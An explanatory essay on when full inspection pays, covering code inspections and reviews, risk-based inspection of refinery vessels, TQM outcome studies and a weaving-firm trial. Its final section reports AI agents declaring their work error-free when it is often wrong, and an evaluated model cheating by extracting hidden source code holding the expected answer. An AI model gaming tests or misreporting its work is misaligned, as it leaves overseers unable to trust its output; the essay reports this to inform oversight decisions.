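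At Lucent, teams first noticed 30% of the defects at the meeting, compared with 5% in Votta's study. *What Makes Inspections Work?* (Porter and Votta, 1997) describes another experiment, with 21 students and 27 professional developers, that may explain some of the difference. Some read a document alone and then met, while others read it alone twice. Those who read it twice found more defects in total, so some of what teams find at meetings may come simply from spending more time on the material. Meetings still helped weed out false alarms.

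The researchers had more success with changes to how people read. In another experiment, teams inspected software requirements. In some teams, each reviewer followed a set procedure to look for a particular class of defect, and these teams found more defects than teams whose members all looked for everything. This supports Schoonard and colleagues' advice that chip inspectors should each look for different flaws. Reviewers with an ordinary checklist did no better than reviewers without one, which is some evidence against Fagan's checklists, although his were for designs and code.

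His slow reading rate has better support. Buck's study at IBM compared 106 inspections of the same piece of code, and teams that covered fewer than 125 lines an hour found significantly more defects. Team size, which ranged from three to five members, made no difference.

Porter and Votta also examined why some of the Lucent inspections found many more defects than others. The code and the people who read it accounted for about half of the variation, while the way the inspection was organized accounted for only 3%. Managers who want better inspections should therefore probably focus more on choosing the readers and less on the meeting.

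### Reviewing each change without a meeting

Lucent soon tried inspections without meetings. *Anywhere, Anytime Code Inspections* (Perpich, Perry and colleagues, 1997) describes a web-based system in which reviewers could see each other's comments as they wrote them, and the code's author could start corrections at once. Early results suggested that inspections took about 25% less calendar time and found as many defects.

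Many companies and open-source projects now work in a similar way. A programmer changes a few files, writes a short explanation and sends both to one or more colleagues. These reviewers see the old and new versions of the code, comment on particular lines, and approve the change when they are satisfied. Programmers call this *code review*. It still covers every change if the team requires it. But unlike formal inspections, it sets no minimum standard for the review, as Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues (2016) note in *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review*. Reviewers don't have to read at 125 lines an hour or record the kinds of error they find.

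In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird studied what this kind of review achieves at Microsoft. They surveyed 873 programmers and testers and 165 managers in 2012. They also watched 17 people at work and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Of the programmers, 44% said their main reason for reviewing was to find defects, and 39% said it was to improve the code in other ways, such as making it easier to read.

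Only 14% of the 570 comments were about defects, mostly simple logic errors such as a wrong condition. Just five comments were about security. The largest group, at 29%, suggested improvements that didn't affect whether the code worked. Some interviewees complained that colleagues commented on formatting because it was easy, and missed serious problems.

Bacchelli and Bird traced this mainly to reviewers not understanding the change. Finding a defect takes more understanding than spotting a badly named variable. 91% of the programmers said unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and reviewers who knew the files gave deeper comments and found subtler problems. They concluded that relying on code review to ensure quality is risky.

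Formal inspections produced a similar mix, so the lighter method may not be the cause of these results. At Lucent, only 18% of the issues that teams recorded at meetings were defects that mattered, while 60% were about style and ease of maintenance and 22% needed no change. Reviewers can also catch most defects while making few comments about them, if the code contains few defects. Bacchelli and Bird didn't measure how many defects the reviewers missed.

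In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied post-release defects in three large open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which programmers use to display and analyse images. For each component they measured *coverage*, the share of changes that anyone had reviewed, and *participation*, how much the reviewers had taken part. They estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two additional post-release defects per component, and low participation with up to five.

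*An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, a longer article by the same researchers, also linked reviewers' expertise to quality. That fits what the programmers at Microsoft said about reviewing unfamiliar code. The result for participation suggests that a team gains little from sending every change to a reviewer who approves it without comment.

These findings are only correlations. The researchers controlled for other features of a component that usually predict defects, but a component that few people want to review may also be poorly maintained, and so have more defects regardless of review. The findings are still better evidence than the companies' own accounts, because they are based on defects counted after release, not on assumptions about how many the reviewers prevented.

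### Why software differs from telephones

Copies of a finished program are identical, so nobody needs to inspect each one. A software company therefore pays for an inspection once, however many people use the program, whereas a telephone plant has to pay to inspect every telephone. But a defect that the software inspection misses reaches every user.

Suppose that inspecting a thousand lines takes 60 hours at $60 an hour, or $3,600, and finds six defects that would otherwise have reached users. Each would have cost $200 more to repair after release, plus an average of one cent in lost time for every user. Whether the inspection pays then depends on how many users the program has:

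| Users | Cost of one escaped defect | Net result of the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $210 | Loses $2,340 |
| 40,000 | $600 | Breaks even |
| 1,000,000 | $10,200 | Saves $57,600 |

A small program for one office may therefore not be worth a full inspection, even if an operating system easily would be. The closest factory equivalent to reading code is checking the drawings or the mould for a part before the machines start, which fits Deming's advice to build quality in.

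New code also has a very high error rate. Aetna's program had eight modules, averaging about 555 statements each. At 46 errors per thousand statements, a typical module contained about 25 errors before inspection. If each module counts as one item, practically all of them were defective, and under the all-or-none rule every one would be inspected unless inspection cost more than it saved on a defective module. An average error rate is also a weaker guide for programmers than for a plant whose process is in statistical control, because each piece of code does something new.

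The record of code inspections is strong evidence against the broad claim that checking everything is wasteful. It is consistent with the break-even rule, which predicts that full inspection will be worth its cost here. It is also consistent with Deming's objection to sorting finished goods, because Fagan's teams inspected code during development, before other people had built on it, and used their records to prevent further errors.

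The claim that inspection weakens responsibility is harder to judge from the software studies. In a Fagan inspection the code's author sits with the team, hears what is wrong and has to correct it, so he can't leave quality to a separate department. One manager at Microsoft thought that having to explain code to colleagues led people to write better code. But none of these studies compared how carefully people wrote code when they expected a review and when they didn't.

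The other two charges also partly hold for software. Inspectors at Aetna left 18% of the known errors for testers to find, and inspectors on one of IBM's own projects left about a third. Reviewers also spend time on faults that someone could have prevented. Porter and colleagues suggested leaving style and maintenance to automated tools or coding standards, which would have dealt with many of the issues that Lucent's developers met to discuss.

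## Matching inspection effort to the consequences of failure

A code inspection that loses money on a small office program can pay for itself many times over on an operating system, where a missed defect costs far more. Owners of refineries and chemical plants use similar reasoning, which engineers call *risk-based inspection*. They inspect a propane vessel more thoroughly than a water tank that is corroding just as fast, because a propane leak could kill people.

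### How refineries choose what to inspect

Until the early 1990s, refineries set inspection intervals by the condition of the equipment. From this they could estimate roughly how likely a vessel was to fail, but not how much harm the failure would do. Kaley (2025), in *Sunsetting API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Semi-Quantitative Methodology*, describes how the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade body, led a joint project to account for both. The project produced API 580, which sets out the principles, and API 581, which gives the formulas. API's codes for piping and storage tanks now let owners plan inspections this way, according to the trade journal Inspectioneering.

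Kaley (2009) writes in *API RP 581 Risk-based Inspection Technology* that in most plants, 80–90% of the risk comes from 10–20% of the equipment. An owner can therefore inspect those few items more closely and often recover the cost by inspecting the rest less.

Under API 581, a failure is a leak or rupture that lets the contents of the equipment escape. Cenosco's *RBI 581 Methodology*, a software vendor's handbook, gives the formula for its probability:

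probability of failure per year = generic failure frequency × management factor × damage factor

The generic failure frequency is an average for that type of equipment. The management factor depends on how well the plant is run, which the owner scores with something like a questionnaire. A score of 0% gives a factor of 10, 50% gives 1 and 100% gives 0.1. The damage factor reflects how much corrosion or cracking the equipment may have, given its material, contents and age, and how well past inspections have measured the damage.

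### One vessel, step by step

Suppose a drum holds a flammable liquid that slowly corrodes it from the inside. The figures here are invented. Drums of this type fail three times in every 100,000 years of service, and the plant's management score is 50%. The engineers estimate the cost of a leak for four sizes of hole, as API 581 recommends, and arrive at an average of $5 million. They assume that this cost stays the same over time, while the damage factor grows:

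| Years since last inspection | Damage factor | Chance of failure per year | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.03% | $1,500 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.09% | $4,500 |
| 8 | 70 | 0.21% | $10,500 |
| 12 | 130 | 0.39% | $19,500 |

The company's limit is $10,000 a year for any one vessel. The drum will pass it a few months before year 8, so the engineers schedule an inspection for then. They also choose the method. A few thickness readings would leave them unsure about the rest of the wall. ReliaWiki's *Probability of Failure* reproduces API categories in which an internal inspection counts as "highly effective" for general thinning only if it covers at least half of the surface and includes thickness measurements.

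If the wall has lost less metal than the engineers assumed, they might lower the damage factor to 15. The estimated risk then falls to $2,250 a year, and the next inspection can wait. If the wall is much thinner than they assumed, they might raise the factor to 300. The estimated risk is then $45,000 a year, and they repair or replace the drum. Kaley points out that the inspection itself reduces only the uncertainty about the drum's condition, not the actual risk. The drum becomes safer only if someone acts on a bad result.

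The all-or-none rule gives the same answer for this drum if four years of service count as one item. Suppose opening and inspecting the drum costs $30,000 and has an 80% chance of catching damage that would otherwise cause a failure. The chance of failure between years 4 and 8 is about 0.6%, so an inspection at year 4 would save 0.8 × 0.6% × $5 million, or $24,000, before the cost of any repair, which is less than the inspection costs. The chance of failure between years 8 and 12 is about 1.2%, so an inspection at year 8 would save $48,000.

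A risk limit therefore works like a break-even rate. For this drum, inspection pays for itself once the average risk over the next four years exceeds $30,000/(0.8 × 4), or $9,375 a year, which is close to the company's limit. For a vessel that costs $3,000 to inspect, the figure would be about $940. A company that applies the same limit to all its equipment will inspect such vessels too seldom to minimize cost. It may have other aims, such as protecting people nearby, and API 581 also lets engineers express risk as the area a leak would affect.

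### Three classes and too few inspectors

The same calculation works for any items that a manager can sort into classes. Each inspection saves s × p × k2 on average, so she should inspect a class if that is more than k1. Suppose inspectors detect 80% of the defects in each of three classes:

| Class | Error rate (p) | Escape cost (k2) | Inspection cost (k1) | Average saving per inspection | Saving per dollar spent |
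|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | $10,000 | $50 | $80 | 1.6 |
| B | 10% | $100 | $10 | $8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1% | $1,000,000 | $200 | $800 | 4 |

With enough inspectors, she would inspect everything in classes A and C and nothing in B, even though B has the most defects. If she can't afford that, she should start with the class that saves the most per dollar, s × p × k2/k1, because moving a dollar from a lower ratio to a higher one always increases the total saving. That class is C, although it has the fewest defects.

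Suppose a manager has $220,000 to inspect work in three classes, A, B and C, with 1,000 items in each. She can inspect all of class C and 400 items from class A, which avoids $832,000 of losses on average. If she instead started with the class that has the highest error rate, she would inspect all of B, all of A and 800 items from C, and avoid $728,000. Her inspectors would find about four defects under the first plan and 89 under the second. If her boss judges her by the number of defects found, she will therefore choose the worse plan.

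She may also struggle to defend inspecting class C. It costs $200,000 and finds 0.8 defects on average, so almost half the time it will find none. Inspectors who rarely see a defect may also get worse at noticing one. If they detected less than 32% of the defects in class C, class A would have the higher ratio, and if they detected less than 20%, inspecting class C would lose money.

When hours are scarcer than money, she should divide the net saving, s × p × k2 − k1, by the hours each inspection takes. The ranking stays the same if cost is proportional to hours, which is roughly true when wages are the main expense. A firm could rank the tasks it gives an AI agent the same way.

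Improving the process can reduce class B's defects even if nobody inspects its items. Those defects cost $10 an item, so a change that halved the error rate would save $5 an item and be worthwhile if it cost less than that.

### Drugs and the limits of testing

Even when a missed defect would have serious consequences, inspection is justified only if inspectors can find the defect. Suppose ten vials in a batch of 10,000 contain bacteria, and testing a vial destroys it. A laboratory that tests 20 vials has a 2% chance of picking a contaminated one. For a 95% chance, it would have to destroy about 2,600. A contaminated vial could kill a patient, but the chance of detection is so low that testing the finished vials can't provide much protection.

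*Process Validation* (2011), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for drug manufacturers, states that quality "cannot be adequately assured merely by in-process and finished-product inspection or testing". It asks manufacturers to control the process especially closely when they can't readily measure a property of the product, such as microbial contamination.

*Process validation* means collecting evidence, from design through commercial production, that a process can consistently make good products. The FDA divides it into three stages. The manufacturer first designs the process and studies what makes its output vary. It then makes commercial-scale batches with the real equipment and staff, and takes more samples than it would in normal production. Once it is selling the drug, it keeps collecting data to check that the process remains in control. How long it continues the extra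 sampling depends on factors such as how complex the process is and how well the manufacturer understands it.

The word "merely" limits the claim, as "dependence" does in Deming's third point. US regulations still require each batch to meet its specifications, and require sampling plans that give statistical confidence. The guidance isn't legally binding, but the law does require manufacturers to validate their processes.

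The FDA wants control over each property of a drug to match the risk that property poses, and treats importance as a matter of degree instead of dividing properties into critical and non-critical. ICH Q9, a guideline that regulators and drug companies wrote together through the International Council for Harmonisation, explains how to assess that risk. The FDA's *Q9(R1) Quality Risk Management* (2023), the current version, has assessors ask what might go wrong, how likely it is and how serious the consequences would be. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, reduce it if it isn't, and review the decision as they learn more. They should review higher risks more often.

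Two of its rules limit what a company can do with a risk ranking. A company shouldn't use a shortage of resources to justify a less rigorous assessment, or use risk management to justify a practice that regulators would otherwise find unacceptable. A drug maker therefore can't drop a required test just because it costs more than it saves.

### Does ranking by risk work?

Kaley believes that risk-based inspection has greatly reduced leaks over 30 years and has often cut costs, because owners dropped unnecessary inspections and stopped opening some vessels they could examine from outside. She has served on API's committee and works for Pinnacle, a reliability consultancy, so she knows the subject well but isn't a neutral judge. If leaks did become rarer, part of the reason may be the safety rules that US regulators introduced for refineries and chemical plants in the early 1990s. Kaley acknowledges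 that unexpected leaks continue, and she wants API to replace the 581 method with one that relies more on data.

Owners have also meant different things by "risk-based inspection". *Risk Based Inspection* (2002), a study published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, cites a 1999 survey of about 50 UK organizations. Roughly half planned inspections by risk, using a wide range of systems. *Industry survey of risk based life management practices* (2002) found no uniform policy across industries, and signs that companies lacked the staff and training to apply the methods. These surveys are old, but they suggest that a good result at one refinery may not carry over to another that uses the same name for a different practice.

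The evidence for targeting inspections is better in workplace safety, because studies of OSHA's inspections used injury records from thousands of workplaces. Engineers who rank pressure vessels have far fewer failures to learn from.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

A plant with 500 drums like the one in the example would have an average of one failure about every 67 years at the generic frequency. Twenty years without a failure wouldn't confirm that estimate, because if the true frequency were five times as high, the plant would still have a 22% chance of having none. The worst accidents are usually missing from a plant's own records, so managers can't tell from those records whether the plant is safe or has been lucky.

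Engineers therefore have to borrow failure frequencies from other plants, although published figures for the same kind of equipment differ, and then adjust them by judgement. If the managers at the imaginary plant scored themselves at 75% instead of 50%, the management factor would fall from 1 to about 0.32. The drum's risk in year 12 would be about $6,200 instead of $19,500, still well within the limit, and the engineers could postpone the inspection by more than four years. That may be right if the plant really is well run, but the inspection would be postponed just as long if the managers had only answered the questionnaire generously.

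An estimate doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. In class C, inspection pays as long as p is above 0.025%, so the manager could have overestimated the error rate almost fourfold and still be right to inspect. Underestimating p is the dangerous mistake. If she believed it was 0.02% when it was really 0.1%, she would stop inspecting and lose $600 an item. In class B, inspection pays above 12.5%. If she estimated 10% and the true rate were 15%, leaving the class uninspected would cost her only $2 an item. She should therefore focus on checking the estimates for items whose failure would be very expensive, even though those are the hardest to check.

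### How risk scores mislead

Many companies avoid probabilities and give each risk a score. Suppose a company scores both probability and cost from 1 to 5, where each extra point means a tenfold increase, and multiplies the two:

| Risk | Probability | Cost | Score | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disaster | 0.01% (1 point) | $1,000,000 (5 points) | 5 | $100 |
| Common nuisance | 1% (3 points) | $1,000 (2 points) | 6 | $10 |

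The nuisance gets the higher score, although the disaster costs ten times as much on average. The company could correct this by adding the points instead of multiplying them, since each point stands for a factor of ten. The disaster would then score 6 and the nuisance 5. Adding wouldn't work on a scale with uneven steps. Scores also leave out the cost of inspection, so they can't show that inspecting an item in class B costs more than it saves.

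In *failure mode effects analysis*, one of the tools that ICH Q9 lists, engineers commonly multiply the scores for severity and likelihood by a third score, which is higher for faults that are harder to detect. The result is useful for deciding which faults to design out, but a manager who uses it to assign inspectors will send more of them to the faults they are least likely to find.

Regulators have noticed such weaknesses. When the FDA announced the 2023 revision of Q9, 17 years after the first version, it gave "high levels of subjectivity in risk assessments" as one of the reasons. The new text warns about poorly designed scoring scales and vaguely defined risks, but acknowledges that companies can't eliminate subjectivity.

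### Neglect at the bottom of the list

An item that ranks low today may rank higher later. British plants have asked to open some pressure vessels less often because the contents are "clean and non-corrosive". HSE's *Establishing the requirements for internal examination of high hazard process plant* considers when that is justified for vessels whose failure would be disastrous. The engineering institute TWI did the work for HSE and summarized it in *Extending the internal examination intervals for pressure vessels using an RBI approach* (2009). TWI accepts that a longer interval may be reasonable, but only if the plant has judged the risk carefully and has safeguards in case conditions change. For example, if a plant switches to a cheaper feedstock that contains a little acid, a vessel that was safe for 20 years may begin to corrode, and nobody will look inside it until the next inspection.

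A few random checks can reveal a change like this at little cost, and they also give producers a reason to stay careful. Inspecting 2% of class B would cost 20 cents per item in the class. If the error rate had risen from 10% to 30%, the inspectors would find defects in about a quarter of the items they checked, and the manager would know that the class was now worth inspecting in full.

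## Did firms that adopted total quality management do better?

Firms that followed Deming in the 1980s and 1990s usually took his advice on inspection as part of a wider programme, *total quality management* (TQM), and researchers have mostly tested the programme as a whole. Their results can show whether firms gained from TQM, but it is harder to tell whether any of the gain came from inspecting less.

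### What a programme contains

Researchers disagree about exactly which practices make up TQM, so they often borrow the criteria of the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, an American prize for well-managed firms. According to Reshef's *So, Is It Really TQM?*, Easton and Jarrell, whose study is described below, counted a management system as TQM if it substantially addressed those criteria. The values behind the criteria include customer-driven quality, continuous improvement, employee development, quality of design, management by fact and a focus on results, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest.

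Some of these affect inspection indirectly. Better design and continuous improvement should prevent defects, leaving inspectors fewer to find. Management by fact depends on data about defects, which often come from inspectors. But nothing on the list calls for less inspection. A firm could meet every criterion with as many inspectors as before, as long as it used what they found.

### Firms that won awards

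In the best known study, *Does Implementing an Effective TQM Program Actually Improve Operating Performance?* (1997), Hendricks and Singhal compared firms that had won quality awards with control firms, treating an award as a sign that a firm had put TQM into practice effectively. Club Excelencia's overview of such studies puts the number of winners at 463. Over ten years, from six years before the first award to three years after it, the average change in operating income was 107% higher for the winners than for the control firms, and the median change was 48% higher. The gap between the average and the median suggests that a few winners did extremely well and the typical winner gained much less.

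Quality Digest described a later report by the same researchers, on nearly 600 publicly traded winners. The control firms were of similar size and faced similar conditions in their industries. The table shows average changes over five years, starting one year before the first award:

| | Award winners | Control firms |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income | 91% | 43% |
| Sales | 69% | 32% |
| Total assets | 79% | 37% |
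| Employees | 23% | 7% |

Most of the winners' advantage seems to have come from growth. A firm whose income rises by 91% and sales by 69% earns about 13% more on each dollar of sales, and the same calculation for the control firms gives 8%. This comparison is rough because the figures are averages across many firms, but it agrees with the 1997 study, in which Hendricks and Singhal found only weak evidence that winners controlled their costs better. Lower costs are the gain one would expect from inspecting less.

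Share prices followed a similar pattern. *The Long-Run Stock Price Performance of Firms with Effective TQM Programs* compared award winners with several matched groups and found no difference during the five years when the winners were introducing their programmes. In the next five years, the winners' shares did better by 38% to 46% on average, depending on the comparison group.

### Were the winners better firms already?

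A firm may win an award because it is well run, and grow quickly for the same reason. Suppose half the firms in an industry are well run and grow by 8% a year, while the other half grow by 3%. Only well-run firms win awards, and TQM has no effect on growth. After five years the winners have grown by 47%. Control firms of the same size, drawn equally from both halves, have grown by 31% on average. A researcher who compared the two groups would credit TQM with 16 percentage points of growth that it did not cause.

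Hendricks and Singhal found that the winners' financial results did not differ significantly from the control firms' in the years before the award. This partly answers the objection that the winners were simply better firms, since better firms should have been ahead in those years too. The share prices also help answer it, because investors already pay more for the shares of a firm they know to be well run. Its shares should do unusually well later only if the firm turns out better than they expected.

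But the period in which the winners pulled ahead began a year before the award. A firm that has just had an excellent year is more likely to win a prize, especially when the judges look for results. Many winners also received their awards from customers, including the big American car makers. A customer may well order more from a supplier it thinks highly of, so the sales growth could have come from that good opinion, whether or not TQM was the reason for it. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because winners of independent awards outperformed their control firms by 73% in operating income, compared with 33% for winners of awards from customers.

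*Causation or Covariation* (York and Miree, 2004) found that award winners generally had better financial results than similar firms both before and after they won. That fits the idea that already successful firms tend to adopt TQM and win prizes. It doesn't necessarily contradict Hendricks and Singhal, who measured changes in performance, because a firm can be more profitable than its rivals for ten years without improving faster than they do. Together, the two studies suggest that TQM may have helped, but they also give good reason to think that comparing award winners with other firms exaggerates how much.

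Studies of award winners also leave out firms that tried TQM without success. Easton and Jarrell (1998), in *The Effects of Total Quality Management on Corporate Performance*, partly avoided this by choosing firms that had begun a programme, whether or not they had won an award. They followed 108 firms that started between 1981 and 1991, and compared each with an estimate of how it would have done without TQM. Both accounting results and stock returns improved, and firms with more advanced programmes consistently improved more. Easton and Jarrell also checked whether staff cuts made at the same time explained the gains, but the data did not support this.

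This is better evidence than a comparison of prize winners. We would expect more advanced programmes to be linked with better performance if TQM worked, but managers who carry through a difficult programme may also be good at other things, and a firm in trouble may abandon its programme before it becomes advanced.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Financial performance of Baldrige Award winners* (Jacob, Madu and Tang, 2012) reviewed the studies of that prize and called the conclusion "somewhat mixed", with some evidence that winners rise in market value. *The link between total quality management practice and organisational performance* (Terziovski and Samson, 1999) surveyed a large random sample of manufacturers in Australia and New Zealand and also found mixed results after allowing for company size and industry. *Total quality beyond North America* (Boulter, Bendell and Dahlgaard,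 2013) points out that most earlier European studies relied on what managers thought of their own firms.

### Which parts of the programme helped?

Powell (1995), in *Total quality management as competitive advantage*, separated the formal techniques of TQM from the behaviour meant to go with them. He found that quality training, process improvement and benchmarking (comparing one's methods with those of the best firms) did not generally give a firm an advantage, but that an open culture, employees with the power to act and committed executives could. He concluded that a firm with these qualities could outperform its competitors whether or not it adopted TQM.

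Powell was looking for competitive advantage, and a firm has none if its rivals can copy what it does. His result therefore doesn't show that the techniques don't work. If every maker of car parts sends its staff on the same course and halves its defects, car buyers are better off but no parts maker has gained on the others. The qualities Powell credits are hard to copy, so they could give an advantage even if they prevented fewer defects than the course did.

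He also relied on executives' own answers. Executives may be more likely to describe their firm's culture as open when the firm is making money. Training is easier to report accurately, because a firm either ran the courses or didn't. Some of the difference between the results for culture and technique may therefore come from how executives answer surveys.

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies, which can reduce the effect of chance but not the effect of a bias that the studies share. *A meta-analysis of the effect of TQM on competitive advantage* (2007) groups TQM practices under five headings: leadership and commitment at the top, teams, culture, training, and efficient processes. The headings are based on Deming's work and three other models, and they don't include the amount of inspection.

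### A randomised trial in Indian weaving firms

Researchers can introduce management practices in randomly chosen firms to find out whether the practices improve firms or better firms are more likely to adopt them. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) did this with cotton weaving firms near Mumbai.

According to an early draft by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2010), also called *Does Management Matter?*, the consulting company Accenture recruited the firms by telephoning 66 of suitable size and offering free advice. Of these, 34 were interested, and 17 agreed to the condition that senior managers spend a day a week with the consultants. The 17 were about as well managed as the firms that stayed out, but they may have been keener to improve, since they accepted that condition.

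The firms averaged about 270 employees, which is large by Indian standards, and they relied on inspection much as Deming described. Their cloth often had oil stains, broken threads or wrong colours. According to IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, 19% of the factory workforce checked and mended cloth. Before the trial, 93% of the plants that would receive the full treatment recorded their defects. Only 29% monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard way of analysing the records and acting on them, so their inspection was almost entirely what Shingo called judgement inspection.

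The researchers randomly assigned 11 firms to treatment and six to control. Consultants spent a month studying plants in both groups and told each plant what it should change. They then stayed in the treatment plants for four more months to help make the changes. They worked from a list of 38 practices in five areas: factory operations, quality control, inventory, human resources, and sales and orders. For quality control, a plant would record each defect by type, and managers would review the records daily and address the causes.

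Treatment plants produced 9.4% more than control plants because they scrapped less cloth and their looms broke down less. Quality defects fell by 43% according to the published article, or by roughly half according to IPA. Total factor productivity, or output relative to all inputs combined, rose by 16.6% in the first year. Since productivity rose by more than output, the plants must have used fewer inputs, about 6% fewer based on these two figures. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, attribute this to smaller stocks and less labour needed for mending. They estimated that annual profit per plant rose by about $325,000, roughly doubling.

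The new practices were profitable for these firms, which also answers an economic objection to prevention. Bloom and colleagues had themselves raised the possibility that where wages are low, checking and mending are so cheap that a weaving firm might be right to let its looms spoil cloth and pay people to repair it. In the 2013 article, they concluded that the firms had not adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Owners had not heard of some of the practices and did not believe that others would raise profits.

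The trial covered only seventeen firms, and their plants were poorly managed to begin with. A plant that already studies its defects every day has less to gain. The comparison probably understates the effect of the whole consulting package, because the control plants also received advice and took some of it. Their adoption of the practices rose by 12 percentage points, while average adoption at more than 100 other plants around Mumbai did not change.

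### What remained in 2017

Programmes like this have a reputation for fading. The management consultancy where two of the researchers had once worked reckoned that its improvements lasted about three years. Bloom and colleagues therefore went back in 2017, and all 17 firms agreed to take part, although one was closing because its owner had died. The table shows the average share of the 38 practices in use:

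| | Before the trial | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment plants | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Control plants | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The treatment plants had lost 40% of their original improvement, and the control plants had lost about two thirds of theirs. The gap between the two groups' simple averages narrowed from 20 percentage points to 14. After adjusting for each plant's starting point, the researchers estimated the gap at about 20 points in both years. By either measure, much of the gap remained just over five years after the consultants last advised the plants.

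Plants were more likely to drop a practice when the plant manager changed, when the directors were busy, or when few other firms used it. This supports Powell's emphasis on commitment from senior leaders, and the evidence is better than his survey could provide. A daily meeting about defects takes someone's time, and a new manager who doesn't see the point of it can stop holding it.

Owners had also copied the practices to their other plants, where no consultant had worked. By 2017 those plants were using nearly as many of the practices as the treatment plants were. The owners spent their own time and money on this, so they probably thought the practices worked.

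Worker productivity was 35% higher in the treated firms than in the control firms. This figure is less reliable than the earlier ones. The researchers could afford only two months of the consultants' time, too little to collect weekly output from each firm's log books, so they had to estimate productivity from simpler data. The treated firms had also since hired more consultants and improved their marketing, which may account for some of the difference.

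### Did the weavers save on inspection?

The trial is more relevant to mass inspection than the award studies are, because its gains came partly from spending less labour on defective cloth. But mending is a failure cost, while checking is an appraisal cost. Suppose a factory has 100 workers, of whom nine check cloth and ten mend it. If defects fall by 43% and mending falls in proportion, the factory needs about four fewer menders. It still needs all nine checkers if they look at every piece as before.

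If the plant then stopped checking, it could do without up to nine more workers in this example. Whether it should stop depends on how customers respond to stained cloth, which the trial did not test. If anything, the consultants had made checking more valuable, because managers now used the checkers' findings every day to trace faults to a loom or a batch of yarn.

The trial also cannot show how much of the fall in defects came from the quality meetings, because the same plants began to maintain their looms regularly, kept the factory cleaner, and introduced performance-based incentives for workers and managers. Regular maintenance reduces thread breaks even if nobody counts them.

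### Certification under ISO 9001

Many firms adopt a narrower kind of quality programme to obtain a certificate. *ISO 9001*, part of the ISO 9000 family, is an international standard for quality management systems. An outside auditor certifies that a firm has documented its procedures and follows them. Firms that issue certificates and the bodies that oversee them advertise many benefits. *Attribution testing of benefits associated with ISO 9000* notes that the American accreditation board claimed 16, including less rework and a larger market share.

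The difficulty is the same as with awards. Firms that are doing well can more easily afford certification, so their better results may not come from it. The paper proposes a method for testing whether certification or something else caused the improvement. A related article, *Shedding light on causation between ISO 9001 and improved business performance* (2008), says that little research had examined how much of the improvement came from certification.

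*Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), by David Levine and Michael Toffel, is one of the more careful studies. It compared certified firms in California with matched uncertified firms, in a sample of nearly 1,000. Certified firms were more likely to survive afterwards, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Matching on past records removes some of the advantage that better firms start with, but it can't remove differences the records don't show, such as an ambitious new director who wants both a certificate and a bigger firm.

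Certification is also a poor test of Deming's third point, because ISO 9001 requires a firm to verify that a product meets its requirements before releasing it. Some firms may have inspected more after certification than before.

### A cost that defect counts leave out

A programme that makes a process more consistent may discourage people from trying anything very different. Benner and Tushman examined this in *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002), using 20 years of patents and ISO 9000 certifications in the paint and photography industries. As firms did more process management, a larger share of their patents built on what they already knew, displacing more exploratory work.

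This might matter because a film manufacturer could make film with fewer defects every year and still lose its customers to digital cameras. A study that followed the firm for five years after an award could miss the problem. The patent data show only a correlation, which may arise because firms in a mature business choose both tighter processes and safer research. The finding still gives managers a reason to exempt some experimental work from production standards.

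This objection applies to reducing variation, which Deming wanted firms to do instead of relying on inspection. Inspecting finished film wouldn't discourage research in the same way, but it wouldn't have saved the company either.

### The experiment nobody ran

There is fairly strong evidence that a serious quality programme can help. The Indian trial shows this for badly managed factories, and the studies of larger American firms point the same way, though the size of the benefit there is uncertain. None of these studies separates the effect of inspecting less from the effects of everything else the firms did, and neither do NUMMI's success or the plants' accounts of quality costs. Most of the studies don't report how much the firms inspected.

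A direct test would start with plants that had already improved their processes and shown a stable error rate. Researchers would randomly choose half of them to stop inspecting every finished item, while the others continued. As the dispute over Boeing's figures suggests, researchers would have to count the defects that reached customers. They would also have to follow the plants for several years to see whether workers became more careful once nobody checked their work, and whether managers kept paying for prevention.

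## The break-even error rate for reviewing an AI agent's output

A manager can use the all-or-none rule to decide whether her staff should review an AI agent's work. She needs the same figures as a plant that buys parts, though some are harder to measure.

An item is now one output of the agent, such as an edited program, a drafted contract or a reply to a customer. The inspection cost, k1, is mainly the reviewer's time. If a reviewer costs the firm $60 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each output, k1 is $15. The escape cost, k2, is what the firm loses when somebody acts on a wrong output, for instance by paying an invoice twice. The error rate, p, is the share of the agent's outputs that are wrong for that kind of task, and s is the reviewer's detection rate. As before, checking everything is cheaper than checking nothing when p is above k1/(s × k2).

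There is some evidence that s is well below 1. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when the screen listed the agent's steps with summaries in between.

A firm could make k1 very small by letting the agent check its own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The agents checked their work almost every time, and when they reported an error, there was one 93% of the time. But when they found no error, the work was correct only 52% of the time. They also repaired only about half of the errors they found. An agent's report that its work has no errors is therefore weak evidence that the work is correct, at least on tasks as hard as the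 ones in that test.

An agent can also get around a check. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. An agent that behaves like this may pass an office's automatic tests without doing the work.

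### Task length and the error rate

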